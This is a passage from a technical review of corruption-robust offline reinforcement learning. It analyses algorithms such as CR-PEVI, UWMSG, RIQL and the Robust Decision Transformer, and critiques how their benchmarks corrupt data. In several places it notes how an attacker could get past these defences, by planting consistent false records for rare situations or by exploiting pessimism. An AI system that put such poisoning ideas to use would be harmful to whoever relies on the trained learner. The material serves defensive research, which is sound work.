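Ye and colleagues' theory assumes that the cumulative corruption ζ is known and uses it to set a parameter of their algorithm. When ζ is unknown, they suggest a default of order $1/\sqrt n$, where n is the number of trajectories. By analogy with online results, this default should keep the error at the same order as on clean data as long as ζ is at most of order $\sqrt n$. If the corrupted fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows, ζ eventually exceeds any such limit. For example, if an adversary changes 1% of one-step trajectories by 1 each, ζ is 0.01n, which exceeds $\sqrt n$ once n is above 10,000.

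In their experiments, they instead tuned the algorithm separately for each task and type of attack, trying two settings for the degree of pessimism and five for the strength of the weighting. On HalfCheetah, they chose a strength of 0.7 for both reward attacks, 0.5 for random changes to the dynamics and 0.2 for adversarial ones, but a real user would not know which of these attacks to tune for.

The only performance measure they report is the return from running each policy in the uncorrupted simulator. Tuning on that return gives the learner the kind of clean feedback that breaks the tie in the impossibility proof. A hospital cannot try ten policies on its patients to get such feedback. Validating on a held-out part of the log does not solve the problem, because that part is corrupt too. A random tenth of the two-action log would contain about 20 records of the rare action, and about 18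 of them would show a success.

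## Regression that gives uncertain samples less weight

R-LSVI's bonus grows with √ε because its analysis assumes that false records do the most damage the regression guarantee allows. Ye and colleagues obtain a smaller bonus with CR-PEVI (corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration), which changes the regression to give less weight to records in parts of the log with little other data. The idea comes from online learning. For nonlinear problems, *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used it to reduce the total loss over T rounds from order $\sqrt T\,\zeta$ to order $\sqrt T + \zeta$, where ζ is the cumulative corruption.

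### Why the ordinary confidence radius is too wide

Take a one-step problem with n records. Each record has a state-action pair $z_i$ and an observed reward

$$y_i = f^*(z_i) + \eta_i + c_i,$$

where $f^*$ is the true mean reward, $\eta_i$ is noise and $c_i$ is what the adversary added, so that $\zeta = \sum_i |c_i|$. Least squares picks the function $\hat f$ that fits the observed rewards best. Since $\hat f$ fits them at least as well as $f^*$ does, expanding the squares gives

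$$\sum_{i}(\hat f - f^*)^2(z_i) \;\le\; 2\sum_i (\hat f - f^*)(z_i)\,\eta_i \;+\; 2\sum_i (\hat f - f^*)(z_i)\,c_i.$$

The noise is random and mostly cancels, contributing only about $\ln\mathcal N$, where the covering number $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The corruption may not cancel, but all functions here lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the last term replaces each error by 1 and gives $2\zeta$. The confidence radius, the square root of the left-hand side, is then of order $\sqrt{\zeta + \ln\mathcal N}$.

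In the two-action log, ζ = 100 and the rare action has 200 records. A radius of $\sqrt{100}$ allows an error of up to $\sqrt{100/200} = 0.71$ in the rare action's mean. R-LSVI allows the same error, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$, although the adversary can shift that mean by only 0.5. For the common action, the same radius allows an error of 0.10, about ten times the shift the adversary could cause.

### The uncertainty weight

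Ye and colleagues minimise $\sum_i (f(z_i)-y_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$ instead, with

$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\Big(1,\ \frac{u_i}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad u_i = \sup_{f,f'} \frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{j}(f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}.$$

The uncertainty $u_i$ is large if two candidate functions can disagree strongly at $z_i$ while nearly agreeing on the logged data as a whole. The parameter α sets how much uncertainty a record can have before the regression gives it less weight, and λ is a regularisation term that Ye and colleagues set to $\ln\mathcal N$.

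For linear functions, $u_i$ is at most $\sqrt{\phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i}$, where $\phi_i$ is the record's feature vector and Λ is the weighted sum of all the $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$. The effective number of records in the direction of $\phi_i$ is $m = 1/(\phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i)$, so the uncertainty is about $1/\sqrt m$, and the record keeps its full weight if m is at least $1/\alpha^2$.

The weights limit what each unit of corruption can do. Let L be the weighted version of the squared error above. By the definition of $u_i$, the error at $z_i$ is at most $u_i\sqrt{\lambda+L}$. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$, which is at least $u_i/\alpha$, leaves at most $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda + L}$, however rare the record is. The corruption term is then of order $\alpha\zeta\sqrt L$ instead of ζ, so

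$$L \lesssim \ln\mathcal N + \alpha\zeta\sqrt{L}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sqrt L \lesssim \alpha\zeta + \sqrt{\ln \mathcal N}.$$

If α is inversely proportional to ζ, the radius stays at the level of the noise.

The drawback of a smaller α is that more records lose weight and the bonus for the affected state-action pairs rises. In the bound on the suboptimality gap, some terms grow with α and others with 1/α. Ye and colleagues balance them by setting $\alpha = H\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N}/\zeta$. On clean data, ζ is 0, so α is unlimited and every record has full weight.

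### Computing the weights

An online learner can compute each new record's weight from the records before it, but in a fixed log each weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues start with every $\sigma_i^2$ at 1, recompute them all from the current values, and repeat until none more than doubles in a pass. The values can only rise, because higher values lower the weights, which leaves less information in the log and makes every record more uncertain. They also cannot exceed $1/(\alpha\sqrt\lambda)$ (or 1, if that is larger), so the procedure must stop. The resulting weights are within a factor of two of the ideal ones, which changes only constants in the proof.

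An example with doses of a drug shows the effect. Suppose that the chance of recovery is proportional to the dose. Of 10,000 patients, 9,800 received a tenth of the full dose and 4% of them recovered. The other 200 received the full dose, for which the true recovery rate is 40%. An adversary turns 100 of their failures into recoveries, so the log shows 90%. The full-dose patients make up 2% of the log but supply two thirds of the information about the slope, since a large dose reveals more about it than a small one. With α = 1/ζ = 0.01, and ignoring λ and logarithms, the procedure gives:

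| Pass | σ² of full-dose records | Their weight | Estimated recovery rate at full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 2 (stops here) | 8.7 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Low-dose records keep their full weight throughout. The error falls from 0.34 to 0.10 because the many low-dose records now outweigh the few at full dose.

In the two-action log, by contrast, the weights do not change the estimates. Each weight depends only on the state and action, so the rare action's 100 false records get the same weight as its 100 genuine ones, and its observed mean stays at 0.9. The improvement comes from the bonus. If an action with $n_a$ records has lost weight, its bonus is about $2\zeta/n_a$, twice the allowance ε/p that repaired the example earlier. The bonus lowers the rare action's value by about 1 and the common action's by about 0.02, so the learner correctly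 chooses the common action.

### CR-PEVI and its guarantee

CR-PEVI applies this regression at every step of the episode, starting with the last. It computes the weights for step h and fits $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ by weighted least squares, which gives $\hat f_h$. It then forms the confidence set

$$\hat{\mathcal F}_h = \Big\{ f : \lambda + \sum_{\tau=1}^{n} \frac{(f-\hat f_h)^2(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)}{(\sigma_h^\tau)^2} \le \beta_h^2 \Big\},$$

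where τ indexes the n trajectories. The radius $\beta_h$ is of order $\alpha\zeta_h + \sqrt{\ln\mathcal N}$, where $\zeta_h$ is the corruption at step h. With high probability this set contains the function that the learner would have fitted with unlimited clean data, $\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}$. The bonus is $\beta_h$ times the uncertainty u of the state-action pair in question, with the supremum now taken over the confidence set. The learner subtracts it, raises negative values to zero, and takes the best action in each state.

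Unlike R-LSVI, CR-PEVI reuses the whole log at every step, so $\ln\mathcal N$ also has to cover the possible next-step value functions. In a linear MDP, $\ln\mathcal N$ is about d².

The bonus is valid, so the gap to the optimal policy is at most twice the bonuses along that policy's path. This gives

$$V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) = \tilde O\Big( H\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CC}\,\ln\mathcal N}{n}} + \frac{\zeta\,\mathrm{CC}}{n}\Big),$$

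where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. CC is a coverage coefficient, defined as n times the average of u²/σ² along the optimal policy's path, at the step where this is largest. The term with ζ comes entirely from pairs on that path that have lost weight.

The difficulty with CC is that it depends on the weights, and so on ζ. To remove them, Ye and colleagues assume a well-explored dataset, in the sense of the coefficient C from their lower bound. CC is then at most 1/C, and the gap is

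$$\tilde O\Big( H\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{C\,n}} + \frac{\zeta}{C\,n}\Big).$$

For a linear MDP with $C$ of order $1/d$, this becomes $\tilde O(Hd^{3/2}/\sqrt n + d\zeta/n)$. The second term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

As long as ζ is at most about $H\sqrt{Cn\ln\mathcal N}$, which is of order $\sqrt n$, the first term is larger and the learner does as well as on clean data, up to constants. The proof shows that every weight equals 1 in this range, so CR-PEVI is ordinary unweighted regression, and it resists the corruption because the log has good coverage. Down-weighting starts only when the corruption could cause more error than chance. In the two-action log, where C = 0.02, this happens at about 14 false records, ignoring logarithms. Fourteen edits can shift the rare action's mean by 0.07, which is about $1/\sqrt{200}$.

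Above this range, the corruption term still vanishes if ζ grows more slowly than n, which a fixed corruption fraction does not guarantee.

### What the assumptions require

The condition on exploration is the most demanding. The abstract's description of the result as needing only single-policy coverage fits the first form of the theorem but not the second. In the two-action log, the optimal policy takes the common action, so CC is about 1.02 and the first form has a corruption term of about 0.01. The second form replaces CC with 1/C = 50 and gives 0.5. Adding a third action that the logger never took, even a useless one, would make C zero and the second bound infinite.

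The first form is enough for finite tables, where the weights cancel and CC is the average of 1/p along the optimal policy's path. Here p is the state-action pair's share of the log at that step. With general features, the weights do not cancel. The optimal policy may rely on a feature direction represented mainly by rare records, and giving those records less weight worsens the coverage of that direction.

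CR-PEVI's bound is linear in ζ, and R-LSVI's is also linear in ε when the log covers every direction. Tran and colleagues list the same rate for both guarantees under uniform coverage. Ye and colleagues contrast their linear dependence with the square root in Zhang and colleagues' bound, but that square root belongs to the result for single-policy coverage, so the comparison is less favourable to CR-PEVI than it looks. CR-PEVI adds a guarantee for nonlinear function classes and for corruption during data collection, as well as the first form of the theorem.

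In the conference version of Ye and colleagues' paper, no continuous class of functions can satisfy the exploration condition unless a single function approximates the whole class. The condition uses a set of functions that approximates every member of the class to within 1/n, and it requires any two functions in the set to have a mean squared difference above 8/n on the data. In a continuous class, at least two functions in the set must lie within 2/n of each other, so their mean squared difference is at most 4/n², which is below 8/n. This report uses the preprint, which avoids the problem by comparing the mean squared difference with the square of the largest difference.

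Another assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires the class to contain the result of applying the Bellman operator to any next-step value function between 0 and 1. This holds in a linear MDP, but for neural networks it holds at best approximately. A larger class makes the assumption more plausible but increases $\mathcal N$. The proof also assumes that the set of possible bonus functions has a bounded covering number.

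The learner also has to know ζ, which sets both α and the radius. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* analyzes the effect of guessing ζ in online learning. If the guess is too high, the guarantee is as weak as if the guess were correct, and if it is too low, there is no useful guarantee. According to the paper, a similar result should hold offline.

### When the rare records are genuine

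Down-weighting discards information whether or not anyone has tampered with the log. In the dose example, if the data are clean and outcomes are equally noisy at both doses, the final weights increase the standard error of the slope by about 40%.

Weighting can do much more harm if the model is wrong. Suppose that nobody altered the dose log and the full dose does cure 90% of patients, because the drug works only above some threshold. The data are the same as before, so the weighted regression again estimates 0.50. That is off by 0.40, while ordinary regression, at 0.74, is off by 0.16. The low-dose records outweigh those of the 200 patients whose outcomes are evidence that the benefit is not proportional to the dose. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the class contains the true function, but the learner cannot tell from the log alone whether the records are false or the model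 is wrong.

Rare records, such as a near-collision in a driving log or an unusual reaction to a drug, are often the most important for safety. A learner with α set for a high level of corruption will learn little from them.

### Weighted maximum likelihood for learned models

Uncertainty weights also work for a learner that estimates the transition probabilities themselves. CR-PMLE, the algorithm in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, takes the rewards as known. It chooses the model that maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the logged transitions,

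$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{\sigma_h^\tau}\log P_h(s_{h+1}^\tau \mid s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau),$$

and keeps every model whose weighted log-likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum at each step. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value over these models. The iteration for the weights is essentially the same, except that the uncertainty measures disagreement between two models by the total variation distance between their predictions.

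The proof is harder than for regression, because corruption in a log-likelihood does not split neatly into uncertainty times the size of the change. To separate the two, the paper assumes that no candidate model's probability for any next state differs from the true one by more than a factor B. Under uniform coverage, with coefficient Cov, the gap is

$$\tilde O\Big( H\log B\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal M|}{n\,\mathrm{Cov}}} + \frac{H\,\zeta_{\max}}{n\,\mathrm{Cov}} \Big),$$

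where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidate models. Another form of the bound needs no uniform coverage, but like CC it depends on the weights. In the linear case Cov is of order 1/d, which makes the corruption term $dH\zeta_{\max}/n$.

CR-PMLE doesn't need Bellman completeness, only a model class that contains the true model. Its other conditions are restrictive. The factor B rules out deterministic environments, since any model that predicted a different next state would give the true next state probability zero. The adversary also cannot send the logger to a state that was impossible under the true dynamics. Because $\zeta_{\max}$ measures relative changes, an adversary who raises the probability of an outcome from 1% to 50% in one trajectory adds 49 to $\zeta_{\max}$, although the total variation distance is only about 0.49. The algorithm has to search over all models and policies,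 and the paper leaves a practical version to future work.

### The neural version

Ye and colleagues built a practical version of CR-PEVI called UWMSG. It is based on MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), an offline method that trains several neural networks to estimate action values, each with its own targets. The policy maximises the networks' average estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. UWMSG uses ten networks and divides each record's squared error by σ². Here σ is the standard deviation multiplied by a tuning constant and then limited to between 1 and 10, so a record can lose up to 99% of its weight.

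The networks' disagreement estimates the theory's $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, which is the variance of the fitted value in a linear model with unit Gaussian noise. UWMSG does not run the full weight iteration, and it makes σ proportional to the uncertainty, whereas the theory makes σ² proportional to it.

The experiments use three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Ye and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 30% of the transitions in four ways. Random reward corruption replaces rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, and the adversarial kind multiplies them by −3 or −5. Random corruption of the dynamics adds noise to the next state, while the adversarial kind moves it, within limits, towards states that a previously trained network rates as poor. The average returns over ten random seeds in the uncorrupted simulator were as follows, with UWMSG first and MSG second:

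| Corruption | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 7,300 / 4,340 | 2,190 / 539 | 2,021 / 1,600 |
| Random dynamics | 1,425 / 213 | 2,279 / 2,123 | 2,116 / 1,553 |
| Adversarial rewards | 1,017 / 243 | 1,433 / 606 | 751 / 651 |
| Adversarial dynamics | 4,144 / −87 | 946 / 506 | 931 / 718 |

UWMSG had a higher average than MSG in all twelve settings, and its overall average was 2,212.8 against MSG's 1,083.6. More than half of this gain comes from two HalfCheetah settings, random rewards and adversarial dynamics. With random rewards, two other unweighted methods, EDAC and SAC-N, also scored above 7,100, so the weights mainly repaired a weakness of MSG. On Hopper the average gain was 29%. UWMSG also had a tuning advantage, because both methods used the same degree of pessimism but only UWMSG has a weighting constant to adjust for each task and attack.

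UWMSG still collapses in some settings. The results table gives no returns on clean data, but a HalfCheetah dataset with randomly corrupted rewards allowed a return of 7,300, so the clean dataset should allow about that much or more. UWMSG's return was 14% of 7,300 under adversarial rewards and 20% under random dynamics. Under random dynamics, the standard deviation across seeds (1,660) was larger than the mean return. On Hopper, UWMSG's return under each adversarial attack was less than half its return under random dynamics.

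The adversarial reward attack is milder than its name suggests. On HalfCheetah it multiplies a random 20% of the rewards by −3, so a true reward of r becomes 0.8r − 0.6r = 0.2r on average. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a learner with enough data would still find that policy. Scores are probably low because the average reward is a fifth of its original size and the noise is much greater.

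All four attacks, including the adversarial ones, choose the records at random, so the effective contamination is about ε everywhere. The experiments therefore do not test the case that uncertainty weights are meant for, in which an adversary concentrates on rare records. The neural weights may be less reliable than the theoretical ones in that case, because they depend on whether the networks disagree and not directly on the number of records. An attacker who plants a few hundred false records supporting the same conclusion could lead ten networks to agree on it, and those records would then keep their full weight.

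## Deep offline algorithms tested on corrupted benchmark data

Deep offline algorithms have no guarantees at the corruption levels used in the UWMSG experiments, so researchers test them by corrupting a public dataset, training on it and measuring the return in the uncorrupted simulator. Ye and colleagues corrupted rewards and dynamics. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also corrupted states and actions in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, and several later papers follow their setup.

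### How the benchmark corrupts a log

The logs come from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. The main tests use the "medium-replay" logs of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, which record an online learner's experience during its training. Yang and colleagues pick 30% of the transitions at random and corrupt one element of each:

| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
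|---|---|---|
| State | Noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Within the same limits, the state in which a critic rates the logged action lowest |
| Action | Noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Within the same limits, the action that the critic rates lowest |
| Reward | A random number between −30 and 30 | The true reward times −1 |
| Next state ("dynamics") | Noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Within the same limits, the next state that the critic rates lowest |

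Yang and colleagues search for the worst change to the data by taking 100 small gradient steps, using a critic (a network that estimates action values) that they trained beforehand on clean data. The critic comes from EDAC, a pessimistic method with many value networks.

Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The table gives average scores over the three robots, first under random corruption and then under adversarial corruption. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions, IQL is implicit Q-learning, and RIQL is Yang and colleagues' robust version of IQL.

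| Corrupted element | Cloning | EDAC | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 / 22.9 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 |
| Action | 25.7 / 11.6 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 |
| Reward | 23.8 / 23.8 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 |
| Next state | 23.8 / 23.8 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 |
| All | 23.7 / 20.5 | 23.5 / 21.7 | 43.6 / 33.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

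RIQL's score fell 17% from its clean-data level under random corruption and 22% under adversarial corruption. IQL's score fell 31% and 46%, and EDAC's fell about 70% in both cases. UWMSG averaged 34.0 and 20.0, better than the unweighted MSG but below IQL.

### Why implicit Q-learning holds up

Like MSG, EDAC trains a policy to take the action with the highest penalised value estimate. If corruption makes the networks overrate an action, the policy will tend to find it. IQL avoids this search. It fits Q(s, a) to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and fits V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions only, giving more weight to the better ones. The policy then imitates the log, with more weight on actions that did better than V. In a table, the result is

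$$\pi(a \mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathcal D}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal D}(a \mid s)$ is how often the log takes action a in state s, and β, which Yang and colleagues set to 3, controls how strongly the policy favours high values.

On the altered two-action log, this rule does well without any robust statistics. The rare action has an observed mean of 0.9 and the common one 0.6, so the odds of taking the rare action are (0.02/0.98) × e^0.9, or about 0.05. IQL takes it about 5% of the time and loses 0.01 per decision, compared with 0.2 for the pessimistic learner. But if the rare action's true mean is 0.9, IQL still takes it only 5% of the time and loses 0.29 per decision.

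The logging policy's action frequencies protect IQL here, but an adversary can forge them by replacing whole transitions. If a state makes up 1% of the log, corrupting 1% of the transitions (ε = 1%) is enough to replace every action that IQL would copy in that state.

Yang and colleagues tested which part of IQL makes it robust by corrupting all four elements at once. When they kept IQL's value estimates but let the policy maximise them directly, the score fell almost to zero, well below that of behaviour cloning. Changing how IQL estimates values lowered the score less. They conclude that the imitation step is the main source of robustness.

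They also prove that IQL trained on the corrupted log falls short of IQL trained on clean data by at most the ordinary errors of imitation plus

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, γ is now the discount factor, M ≥ 1 measures coverage (smaller is better), and ζ is a version of cumulative corruption that also counts changes to states and actions. The theorem does not explain the experiments. With the experiments' γ = 0.99, the bound is larger than any possible loss unless Mζ/N is below 0.0001, but the experiments corrupt 30% of the records. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the optimal value function, so it does not account for how a false value at one step spreads to earlier steps.

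### What RIQL adds

IQL's weak point is corrupted next states. They make some of the regression targets wildly wrong, and squared error gives those few records a large influence on the fit. RIQL uses the Huber loss instead:

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

Once a record's error x exceeds δ, its pull on the fit stops growing. (Yang and colleagues' appendix describes a small δ as bringing the loss close to squared error, which is the reverse of what the formula does.)

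Their supporting lemma is that Huber regression recovers the right values even when extreme errors are common, provided that the errors average zero. A deliberate attack need not satisfy this condition, though sensor noise may. In the two-action log, no reward is more than 1 away from any sensible estimate, so with δ = 1 the Huber loss is the same as squared error and the rare action's estimate stays at 0.9. With δ = 0.1, the estimate rises towards the most common outcome, reaching 0.99, compared with 0.93 for the common action.

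RIQL's second change is to train three or five value networks and use a low quantile of their estimates. Standard IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. This helps against most kinds of corruption, because networks disagree more on corrupted records, and a lower value gives those records less weight in the imitation step. But when next states are corrupted, repeatedly taking the minimum can push the values down without limit, so RIQL uses the quantile as a milder penalty.

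The third change is to rescale every state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling rarely matters on clean data, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption. The Huber loss contributed most when all four elements were corrupt. In separate tests, it helped more with corrupted rewards and next states, while the quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions.

RIQL has limits even on this benchmark. When Yang and colleagues doubled the maximum size of adversarial changes to actions, its score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. With 20% of transitions corrupted at random and smaller changes to states, RIQL averaged 34.5 on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks with rare rewards, compared with 19.4 for IQL.

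### Sequence models

The Decision Transformer (DT) does not estimate values. Its input is a stretch of a trajectory, including the total reward still to come at each step, and it learns to predict the logged action. At run time, the user specifies a high total reward. A false state does less harm than in value-based methods, because DT also uses the preceding steps and has no value estimate to pass the error backward. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DT averaged 51 under random state corruption, ahead of RIQL's 39, but only 21 under random action corruption, because it learns to predict the logged actions.

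Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, turn DT into the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). RDT predicts rewards as well as actions, and adds three techniques:

- During training, it randomly blanks 10% to 20% of the internal features that represent each state, action and total reward, so that the model does not depend on any one of them.
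- It multiplies a record's loss by $e^{-\beta\Delta^2}$, where Δ is the prediction error, so that records the model finds implausible count for less.
- Halfway through training, it starts to replace actions or rewards whose prediction errors are extreme outliers with the model's own predictions. In one test, 80% to 90% of the records flagged at that point were really corrupt.

The second and third techniques assume that false records are hard to predict, which is reasonable when those records are scattered. If an attacker supplies most of the records for a rare situation and makes them consistent with each other, the model will learn to predict them. The genuine records will then have the large prediction errors, and the correction step may overwrite them.

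RDT's clearest advantage is on small datasets. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the trajectories for the three robots and 1% for Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks, and used the full Kitchen datasets. With 30% of the records corrupted at random, RDT averaged 57.8, compared with 45.1 for DT and 29.3 for RIQL. Under adversarial corruption, the averages were 54.3, 41.7 and 30.1, respectively.

On the full robot datasets the order is less clear. Xu and colleagues store each state once per trajectory, so corrupting it also changes the next state of the record before it, and their state results do not match Yang and colleagues' setting. Action and reward corruption do match, with the same datasets, rate and size. The averages over the three robots under random corruption are:

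| Method | Actions, Yang and colleagues | Actions, Xu and colleagues | Rewards, Yang and colleagues | Rewards, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 72.7 | 57.8 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| UWMSG | 65.7 | 47.4 | 55.6 | 51.3 |
| DT | 20.7 | 52.4 | 60.9 | 52.3 |
| RDT | not tested | 54.0 | not tested | 59.0 |

RIQL scores slightly higher than RDT even in Xu and colleagues' own runs, although they trained RIQL for one million steps instead of three million and acknowledge that it probably needed more. RDT's higher overall average on the full datasets, 53.3 to 47.0, comes entirely from state corruption. DT's score under action corruption differs by 32 points between the two papers, more than the gap between most of the methods. Small differences in such tables are therefore weak evidence of which algorithm is more robust.

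### Repairing the log, and other recent methods

RDT does not correct states, because they have too many dimensions to predict well. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) corrects them with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its trainer has added in known amounts. ADG trains a first model only at high noise levels, where the added noise is much larger than the difference between clean and corrupted records. The amount of noise this model then detects in a record indicates whether the record is likely to be corrupt. A second model, trained on the records judged clean, repairs the others using the steps around them.

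Liu and colleagues also tested deleting every corrupted record, using perfect knowledge of which records were corrupted. The algorithms still did not fully recover, especially on small datasets, and sequence models failed on the broken trajectories. This suggests that detection alone will not solve the problem. ADG improved every algorithm they combined it with, including RIQL and RDT. But its theory treats corruption as noise of limited size added to a genuine record, so a plausible invented record could pass the test and become part of the second model's training data.

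Other methods change the learner. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which uses Bayesian inference to capture the uncertainty that corrupted data cause. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) suggest that corruption leads training to solutions where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. They modify IQL and RIQL to use an optimiser that avoids such solutions, and report consistent gains on D4RL under random and adversarial corruption.

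*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies learners that train first on logged data and then online. Both sets of data are corrupted, so the learner can't rely on new experience to expose false records, as it can in the two-history example. The paper's method, RPEX, is meant to keep improving the policy despite the corruption.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses the OGBench benchmark and replaces 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method performed best at every noise level on a cube-moving task, but on a maze task it outperformed ReBRAC only at 40%. If the robot carried out the random actions, as the description suggests, the records are accurate and the data simply come from a worse policy. These results cannot be ranked against those on D4RL, a different benchmark.

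### Good policies from wrong rewards

A learner can also do well on corrupted rewards because its performance depends little on them. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets, the policies learned from wrong rewards beat both the logging policy and behavior cloning, and a few beat the policies learned from the true rewards.

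Their explanation combines pessimism with a pattern in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids any path that leads out of the data, whatever the rewards. It behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \text{ never leaving the logged state-action pairs},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the learner does well even though it is maximising the wrong thing. They call such data positively biased.

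In the Hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the log contains long records of good hopping and short records of bad hopping. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the true reward averages 0.6 per step, and someone negates all the rewards. An episode in which the robot stays upright throughout is then worth −60. One in which it falls after 20 steps has collected only −12, but the log has no data for the other 80 steps. A learner that assumes the worst possible reward of −1 for each missing step values this episode at −92 and therefore ranks staying upright higher.

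This depends on how the learner treats the fall. If it counted a fall as the end of the episode, with no further reward, falling would be worth −12, more than hopping. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of episodes that ended in a fall from the Hopper and Walker2d logs before training on wrong rewards.

The effect disappeared where the data lacked such a pattern. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, and there the policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning, except on expert data, where staying within the data means acting like an expert. The medium-replay logs of Hopper and Walker2d contain many behaviours, some of them poor, so a policy can stay within the data and still perform badly. On these logs, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than true ones.

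The survival instinct therefore helps against poisoned rewards when the log comes from competent behaviour and the attacker can change only the rewards. If a hospital log contains only acceptable treatments, for example, false outcomes have a limited effect on what the learner does. The instinct does not help in the two-action log, because both actions are in the data. An attacker who can insert or delete transitions can even exploit the instinct, by inventing records that make a harmful path look familiar or by deleting the records of a good path so that the learner avoids it.

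Zhang and colleagues' guarantees are stronger when the dataset covers every action, but the survival instinct works best when bad actions are missing from the dataset. A dataset with a few records of many bad actions has neither advantage.

Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much its score depends on the rewards. This control matters for Xu and colleagues' tests because their Adroit logs come from experts. Behavior cloning ignores rewards, so its average score on those logs stays at 70 however an attacker changes the rewards.

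### How adversarial the benchmarks are

Both papers compute their adversarial changes against a different algorithm from the one they defend. Yang and colleagues use EDAC's critic to attack RIQL, and Xu and colleagues use IQL's critic to attack RDT, which has no critic of its own. Both critics are trained on clean data and stay fixed. The attacks do not account for RIQL's Huber loss and quantile or RDT's correction step, so they are not optimized to get past them.

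The attack on states is clearly far from the worst case, since a worst-case change would do at least as much damage as random noise within the same limits. All seven methods in Yang and colleagues' main comparison scored higher on average under adversarial state corruption than under such noise, including EDAC, whose own critic guided the attack. The attack on next states is weak for a different reason. It makes the selected records look worse whether their actions are good or bad, whereas the attack on the two-action log worked by making one bad action look better.

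The reward attacks mostly add noise, as does the attack on UWMSG. On average, negation multiplies every reward by 0.4 and random replacement multiplies it by 0.7, so the best policy stays the same.

As in the UWMSG experiments, all of these attacks corrupt randomly chosen records. On Hopper they alter about 120,000 of 402,000 transitions, but because these are spread at random, contamination is only about 30% throughout the dataset. Attacks that target particular records are a separate line of research.

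Tuning makes the tests even easier. Yang and colleagues searched up to 24 combinations of RIQL's three main settings and list a separate choice for each robot, corrupted element and type of attack. As with UWMSG, they report performance only as the return in the clean simulator. Xu and colleagues use the same settings for a whole group of tasks, which is more realistic, but they vary the settings depending on which element is corrupted. They also switch on action correction only when the actions are corrupt, and reward correction only when the rewards are, which again assumes that the user knows what kind of corruption the data contains.

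The results are good evidence of how these algorithms handle faulty sensors and careless data entry, where errors are scattered and someone may know which instrument failed, but weak evidence of how they handle an attacker who knows the algorithm.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) lets the attack adapt to the defence. The learner is a transformer trained on many different tasks. In a new task, it chooses each action based on the actions and rewards so far, without updating its weights, so the network itself acts as a learning algorithm. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training has finished by falsifying those rewards.

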